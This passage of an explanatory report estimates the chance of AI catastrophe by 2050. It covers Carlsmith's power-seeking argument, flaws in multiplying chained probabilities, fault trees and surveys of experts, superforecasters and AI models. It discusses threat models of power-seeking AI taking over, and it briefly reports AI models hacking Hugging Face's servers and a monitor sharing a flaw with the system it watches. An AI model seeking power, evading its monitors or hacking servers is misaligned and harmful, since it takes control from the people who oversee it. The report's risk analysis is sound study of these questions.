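The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. The probabilities of power-seeking AI causing $1 trillion of damage by 2070 are similar, at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree most about whether that damage would grow into a takeover, which Carlsmith considers eight times as likely as they do. They also disagree about whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers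 largely an ethical question. Replacing their probability for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities to 0.5%.

When asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. As with LEAP's medians, these two figures can differ without anyone making a mistake. But the gap could also mean that multiplying made their estimates too low.

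Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, also asked other people to review the argument. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes comments from an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, put the probability at 0.4% by 2070, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, but still thought the risk justified major efforts to understand and reduce it.

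### Moving the deadline to 2050

Carlsmith's probabilities for his last five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is his estimate of the risk if people can build APS systems in time. To adapt his forecast to 2050, a forecaster first needs the probability that such systems arrive early enough.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists several forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, which it defines as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The earliest is 2027, from forecasters including Kokotajlo. The median forecast on Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. An older model based on comparisons with biology gives 2040, and a survey of AI researchers published in 2024 gives 2047.

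These dates can be turned into rough probabilities by assuming that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median is m years away, the chance of arrival within t years is

1 − 2^(−t / m).

Suppose the later steps take five years, so the systems must arrive by the end of 2045, which is 19 years from the end of 2026:

| Median arrival | Chance of arrival by the end of 2045 | Existential catastrophe by 2050 |
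|---|---|---|
| 2027 | almost 100% | 7.9% |
| 2032 | 89% | 7.0% |
| 2040 | 61% | 4.8% |
| 2047 | 47% | 3.7% |

A 20-year difference in the median only about doubles the result. Even if APS systems existed today, the result would be 7.9% with Carlsmith's other numbers.

But the other numbers may depend on the date. When Carlsmith gave the alignment premise 40%, he took into account that researchers had 50 years to make progress. If a forecaster who expects AI in 2032 raises that 40% to 60%, her total goes from 7.0% to 10.5%.

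The definitions don't quite match either. An APS system has to excel at only some tasks, so it could arrive well before AI that excels at all of them. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

The usual objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that they commit the multiple-stage fallacy, a term associated with Yudkowsky. Almost any event can look unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability.

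One cause is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose safe AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to build, and disaster takes three steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if safe AI is hard to build and a 10% chance if it is easy. At the outset each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%.

But once the first step happens, safety is probably hard. The chance of the next step is then 82%, and if that happens too, the chance of the last is 89%. The correct total is

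0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%,

nearly three times as high. To get this right, a forecaster judging the last step of Carlsmith's argument has to imagine living in a world where the previous five have all come true.

People may also avoid probabilities close to 100%. Five steps that each have a 99% chance multiply to about 95%, but someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 59%. Each extra step then lowers their answer by at least a tenth, even if the step is almost certain.

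Rob Bensinger raised this objection in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Carlsmith announced his argument. He also argued that if a claim is true, a careful study of it shouldn't end with about 94% confidence that it is false, and that such a result suggests a flawed method. That seems too strong, because events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Bensinger acknowledged that someone drawing from an urn with seventeen colours of ball can reasonably be about 95% sure of not drawing magenta.

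Carlsmith agreed that long chains can mislead, but pointed out that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he restated his argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He admitted this was only a partial test, because he was already used to thinking with the six premises.

Another commenter noted that good forecasters often break geopolitical questions into up to about four steps. People tend to overestimate how likely a quarrel between countries is to become a war, and working through the steps usually corrects this. That is some evidence that multiplying the probabilities of steps can improve an estimate, although these forecasters know how often past quarrels led to wars, and nobody has similar records for superhuman AI.

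### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

The total also depends on whether the forecaster lists what must go wrong or what must go right. Suppose she gives a 60% chance each to researchers solving alignment, companies deploying AI carefully, and society being able to correct failures, and treats the three as independent.

If disaster requires all three to go badly, its probability is 0.4³ = 6.4%. If safety requires all three to go well, the probability of safety is 0.6³ = 21.6%, which leaves 78.4% for disaster. Her beliefs about the three issues are the same in both cases, but the second answer is about 12 times as high.

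The difference comes from futures in which some things go well and others go badly. The chain of steps to disaster counts them all as safe, while the chain of steps to safety counts them all as disasters. These mixed futures have a combined probability of 72%, so she needs to estimate their risk separately:

| What happens | Probability | Risk of disaster | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three go well | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |
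| One goes badly | 43.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Two go badly | 28.8% | 30% | 8.6% |
| All three go badly | 6.4% | 100% | 6.4% |
| Total | 100% | – | 17.2% |

Neither framing is automatically better, because disaster can seem almost certain when an estimate lists several moderately likely routes to it, and very unlikely when the estimate lists many conditions it requires.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) bases the calculation on four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the forecaster multiplies their chances of failure.

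If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of failing given that the others have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. For the risk to be 1% with equal chances, each story would need about a 68% chance of success. This is a useful test for anyone who thinks the risk is tiny, because they have to identify at least one way of surviving that they are very confident in.

This approach covers more routes to disaster than Carlsmith's because it doesn't specify how AI destroys humanity. But it is still a chain of four failures, so it can underestimate the risk. For example, if a ban fails because companies and governments are racing each other, they will probably be worse at detecting dangerous systems too.

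### When the probabilities are uncertain

A forecaster may be unsure what probability to give each step. Economist Alex Bates studied this uncertainty in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Bates asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumes AGI has been invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

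Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the simulations produced a risk below 3%, while around 5% produced a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of these results.

Many results are low because one low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't change the product.

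But a forecaster can think the risk is probably low and still give disaster a high probability. Suppose she thinks there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, safe AI is easy and the risk is 0.1%. In the other, it is hard and the risk is 40%. Her probability of disaster is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%.

The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 2.5%, which is too low. Among 1,000 hypothetical planets, half where safe AI is hard and half where it isn't, about 200 would have a disaster, nearly all of them in the first half. An insurer that sold each planet $100 of disaster coverage for $2.50 would pay out an average of $20 per policy. A person who is unsure which risk level is correct should therefore use the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely she thinks each level is. Combining different people's estimates is a separate problem, and a geometric mean may be reasonable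 there.

The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulations was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. It is lower than 18.7% only because Bates also averaged the answers to each question using geometric means, which are pulled up by answers close to 100%. If the steps are independent, uncertainty about them doesn't lower the probability, because the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

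Picking each step's answer separately can also distort the average. Suppose one respondent gives 20% to all six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the average product falls to 2.8%, because most simulations combine their answers in a way neither would accept.

Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlations between the steps, and later tested their effect by keeping each respondent's answers together. This raised the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

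The spread of results still helps in deciding what to investigate. If research could show the forecaster which of the two worlds she lives in, her 20% would become either 0.1% or 40%, and she might want very different policies in each. In Bates's simulations, one of the best signs of a low-risk world was a low probability that misbehaving AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. This is also the step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most.

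### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith's premises leave out some power-seeking disasters. For example, someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters like these. He excludes people misusing AI, as well as misaligned AI that causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

The routes he excludes could matter more than the ones he covers, as they do in the estimates from *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*.

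Growiec and Prettner use a tree with two routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it takes over decision-making if it arrives. Given a takeover, p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they aren't, p₄ is the probability that they later turn out to be wrong and the AI can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, the total risk is 12.5% + 6.25% = 18.75%, so leaving out the later failure would miss a third of it.

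This tree also allows for a gradual loss of control. People might hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so are more efficient, without any AI having to seize power. But Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and misuse, so anyone estimating the total risk from AI would need to add them.

Two people can reach nearly the same total from very different beliefs. One of Growiec and Prettner's made-up examples assumes that transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over. With a 30% chance of initial misalignment and a 50% chance of a later failure, the total is 19.5%. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a similar total, but better control of AI would reduce the risk for different reasons and by different amounts in the two cases.

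Engineers handle several routes with a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, so their conditional probabilities are multiplied. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If three routes are independent and have probabilities a, b and c, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c).

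For routes of 4%, 3% and 1%, this is 7.8%. Adding them gives 8%, which slightly overcounts cases where more than one route happens.

Allowing for common causes of failure is harder. Suppose two safeguards against dangerous AI each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a flaw they share, both fail together 5.3% of the time. Safeguards could easily share a flaw if companies use the same AI model to run a system and to monitor it.

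Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure and follows what could happen next, in a sequence much like that of Carlsmith's premises. Reactor engineers can estimate many of the inputs from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there are no comparable records for AI takeovers.

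Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and to write down their evidence and assumptions. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities and other features to find possible hazards, then trace how each could harm society. This makes it easier to notice a missing route to harm or a cause that several routes share, but the probabilities still depend on the assessors' judgement.

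### From damage to catastrophe

Carlsmith's premises move directly from $1 trillion of damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could fall between the two, so his overall estimate isn't the probability of a catastrophe as defined here.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate these outcomes in their October 2026 analysis. In one kind of pathway, an AI failure spreads and becomes a catastrophe after attempts to stop it fail. The catastrophe becomes existential only if humanity also fails to preserve or rebuild what it needs for a viable future. In another, people gradually hand authority to AI and lose any realistic way of taking it back, perhaps without a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no probabilities and warn that evidence for one step doesn't establish the whole pathway.

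Someone using this structure can estimate catastrophe first and recovery afterwards. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 4% chance by 2050, a 10% chance that humanity then never recovers, and a 2% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. Her probability of existential catastrophe is

0.04 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 2.4%.

She shouldn't automatically treat prevention and recovery as independent, because the same governments and infrastructure may be needed for both.

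To estimate the probability of catastrophe, she can use Carlsmith's premises up to the one about $1 trillion of damage, then add a step for mass deaths. His numbers give an 18.5% chance of that much damage by 2050 with the 2032 arrival date, and 9.7% with the 2047 date. If she thinks one in ten failures that damaging would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years and before the deadline, her probability of catastrophe is 1.8% with the earlier arrival date and 1.0% with the later one.

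Her guess of one in ten for mass deaths affects the result more than the arrival date does. For a similar step, in which the damage grows into permanent disempowerment, Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters gave 5%. Replacing her guess with those figures, with arrival in 2032, would give an overall probability of 7.4% or 0.9%.

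## What experts, superforecasters and AI models say

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts, in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP, of almost exactly the event estimated here, the death of a tenth of humanity because of AI by 2050. In September 2026, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives AIRO's first results alongside the LEAP forecasts that aren't conditional on AI progress.

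| Event by the end of 2050 | Who gave the forecast | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe | Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | 5% |
| AI catastrophe | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | Four AI models in AIRO | 10 September 2026 | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 4.2% |
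| Catastrophe from any cause | Four AI models in AIRO | 10 September 2026 | 8.5% |
| AI extinction | Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 0.03% |
| AI extinction | Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | 1.1% |
| Major harm event caused by AI | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 62% |
| Major harm event caused by AI | LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 70% |
| Major harm event caused by AI | Members of the public in LEAP | May–June 2026 | 35% |

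The medians for an AI catastrophe range from 0.73% to 6%. Several well-known surveys are not in the table because their questions have a different deadline or none.

### The tournament and LEAP

The tournament's participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers couldn't wait until 2050 to reward the best forecasters, so for distant events they rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

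Only 30 AI experts answered the question about an AI catastrophe, so their median of 5% is imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives confidence intervals for a similar question, the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an interval from 0.10% to 0.75%. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and general experts on existential risk gave 4.75%. Every group of experts gave a much higher probability than the superforecasters, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

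*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a much larger panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In LEAP's ninth round, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The tournament's AI experts had given 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same dates.

The two panels consist of different people, so their forecasts don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The forecasts for 2030 even suggest that experts have become more worried. The tournament's 0.35% covered a little over eight years, while LEAP's 0.3% covers only four and a half, so LEAP's forecast implies a yearly risk about 50% higher.

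LEAP's major harm event requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so one airliner crash caused by an AI error could qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it happens by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance that the event happens by 2050 gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

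The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often. Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts on questions about AI. Their median for this event was higher than the experts', although in 2022 the tournament's superforecasters had given a catastrophe a much lower probability than its AI experts did.

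### Four AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models every week. It uses the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and takes no more than one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

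On 10 September, the four models' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest probability, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, because they average 6%, so Opus 5 was far below the other three.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three people working separately, because two companies made all four models and the models can find the same published forecasts online.

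The Forecasting Research Institute also asks the models how their forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then repeats its risk forecasts assuming a higher or lower score. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own predictions, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

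In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) reports later forecasts, from around late September. These were below 0.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and below 5% for one by 2050. The 2050 forecast for AI had fallen by more than a percentage point in a few weeks, while the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was still 8.5%.

One model can cause a drop of that size. Suppose the four forecasts are 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If one model's forecast drops from 6.5% to 4%, the median falls to 4.75%. The same thing could happen if a newer model replaced one of the four. A small movement on the dashboard is therefore weak evidence that the risk itself has changed.

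### AI researchers and a question without a deadline

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in the previous year. Some of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to this report's definition of existential catastrophe.

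Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question. The general version asked about "future AI advances" and had no deadline. Another asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third asked about the next 100 years.

| Version in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
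| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for all the ways together, which looks like the conjunction fallacy again. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because the shares of researchers who gave each outcome at least a 10% chance differed by only four percentage points.

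AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. Their median answer to the general question was 10%, and their mean was 18.3%.

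The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out, so they don't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

### Medians and means

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% in just over a year overstates how much more worried researchers became. Across all three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small shift in answers brings the share giving at least 10% above half.

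*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the mean answer to the general question in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because a few people gave answers far above 5%, while nobody could answer below 0%.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, much like the real survey. The two highest answers account for almost three quarters of the mean. Two small changes show what each average can miss:

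- If both people at 5% move to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to 17.4%.
- If the people at 50% and 70% both move to 20%, the mean falls to 8.4%, but the median stays at 5%.

In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median estimate was 5% in both years, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

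The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. The mean is the probability you would have if you were going to adopt the view of one respondent chosen at random. A few very high answers can raise it a lot, whether they are careless or come from people who have noticed a real danger. Comparing one group's mean with another's median can therefore make the groups appear to differ threefold even when their views are distributed identically.

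### The same question put to language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question verbatim to language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. Across the 241 models in the analysis, the median was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'.

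More expensive models tended to produce higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, though the maximum setting raised the top of its 90% interval by 2.7 percentage points. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. When models were asked for the most likely cause, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI.

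Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements, since the models may have learned from published surveys that used the same question. The models referred to surveys, forecasters or experts in 18% of their explanations. He warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

The 10% can't confirm or contradict AIRO's 6%. The question has no deadline, includes disempowerment without mass death, and leaves out catastrophes from which humanity recovers. Suppose a model gives 10% to Kauk's question, expects half of that risk to fall after 2050, and expects half of the earlier risk to be disempowerment in which few people die. That leaves

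10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that is also existential. The model would then have to add the catastrophes that humanity survives and recovers from. If those came to 3.5%, its total would be 6%, and its two answers would be perfectly consistent.

### A much lower threshold

Some of the most alarming estimates come from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 experts took part in three rounds in late 2025 and estimated the risk over the next five years. Under business as usual, their mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competition between developers or countries. Even with pragmatic safety measures, all 24 types of risk stayed above 5%.

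But a catastrophe as defined here requires about 800 times as many deaths as the study's threshold of one million, and the study's alternative threshold of $100 billion in losses is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm in which a risk could reach the top level, including privacy and democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match in severity across these areas. For instance, a permanent slide into authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

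The experts' figures imply at least a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI by this standard, because that is their figure for the largest single risk. We can't combine all 24 probabilities into one because the types of risk overlap by an unknown amount. If they were independent, and 18 had a 10% chance each and the other six a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 89%.

The closest comparison is with LEAP's major harm event, which has the same $100 billion threshold. LEAP's experts gave it a probability of roughly 16% by 2031. Since 50 deaths are also enough to meet LEAP's definition, its figure should be higher than the Delphi study's, other things being equal. The Delphi figure could be higher because its experts assumed no new safety measures, because they included harms without deaths or financial losses, or because their figures are means.

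### Differences that remain

Some disagreements remain even when the forecasts cover the same event and deadline. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question at the same time, and the experts' median was about seven times as high. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2050 was 1.1%, higher than the superforecasters' 0.73% for an AI catastrophe, even though extinction is far harder to reach. Different interpretations of the 10% threshold for a catastrophe cannot explain that result.

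The same test works for some public statements. Harford reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He must also put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 above 10%, because killing all humans within that decade would be one. Hubinger therefore really does disagree with LEAP's median expert, and his probability is at least five times as high.

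The gap between LEAP's experts and AIRO's models is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the two groups' questions only as similar, and the models answered theirs three months after the experts did. In those three months, AI models hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If LEAP's experts had answered in September, their median might have been higher than 2%.

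LEAP's experts and AIRO's models seem to disagree only about the risk from AI. Subtracting the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from the median for a catastrophe of any cause leaves 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for the models. Both are rough, but close to the historical rate of 2.4%.

There is much less evidence that the AI researchers at 10% and LEAP's experts at 2% disagree. The researchers were estimating the probability of existential catastrophe with no deadline, so one person could consistently give both answers. Converting the researchers' answers to probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would require assumptions about timing, disempowerment and recovery that the survey doesn't provide.

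People can still disagree widely after considering the same question and discussing it at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 participants who were either worried or sceptical about AI. The typical worried participant's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 22.7 percentage points higher than the typical sceptic's. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow this gap, but the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to narrow it by only about 1.2 points.

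## How far these forecasters can be trusted

Until 2050 is over, researchers can judge forecasts of an AI catastrophe only indirectly, for example by the forecasters' record on questions that have already resolved.

### The tournament's first results

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

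On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than there was. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
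| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the experts' probability for all of them together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models helps explain all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Counting them as one gives a ratio of about 2.5, which is only modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

The experts also expected more change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. So experts may simply expect rapid change in their own fields, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

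Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

### Does an error about capabilities matter?

Someone who underestimated AI progress has probably also underestimated the risk of catastrophe, but the second error could be small. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 20% chance that dangerously capable AI arrives in time to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and a 3.65% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her overall probability is 0.73%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the tournament. If she raises the 20% to 60% after seeing the test results, her overall probability becomes 2.2%. Even if she were certain that such AI would arrive in time, her overall probability would be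 3.65%, below the experts' 5%.

Her estimate of the conditional risk might rise too, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research. But she can learn very little from an AI's score on a mathematics test about whether people could control a much more capable system.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the resolved questions differed from the others in their views on long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore can't settle the dispute by siding with the forecasters who have been most accurate so far. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

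### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant events. Under this method, the organisers recruit a reference group, ask other forecasters to predict its median answer, and pay them more the closer they get. If a forecaster expects the reference group to look hard for the truth, her best prediction of its answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without consulting each other because each expects the others to choose it.

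Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the real outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that forecasters under reciprocal scoring spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

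This is good evidence that the method makes people work hard, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI catastrophe, because the reference group may share a mistake. Anyone paid to predict the superforecasters' answer about the Mathematical Olympiad should have said about 2.3%, even if she thought the chance of a gold medal was about 50%. Similarly, a forecaster who believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% but expects the reference group's median to be 1% earns the most by answering 1%.

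Forecasting websites can create a similar incentive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports a top-50 Metaculus forecaster's opinion that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the community median.

The tournament reduced this problem by asking people to predict others' forecasts as well as give their own. Researchers could then check whether those who predicted others well had different views about the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

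The paper suggests that the forecasters who best predicted others' estimates plausibly also understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. But they may simply have assumed that others think roughly as they do. If everyone assumes this, a person whose own estimate is 1% will predict a group with a median of 1% very well, and a person at 32% will predict it badly, whatever the true risk is.

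### Contests between people and AI

AI systems now compete with superforecasters on questions that resolve fairly soon. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several language models, which first search for up-to-date information.

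ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier post, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

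The claim of parity has some weaknesses. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to use a statistical method to compare them with AI systems answering later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.)

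It also reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices supplied to them. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and they didn't do significantly better than the prices after the correction either.

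Recent contests also suggest that AI and human forecasters are close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

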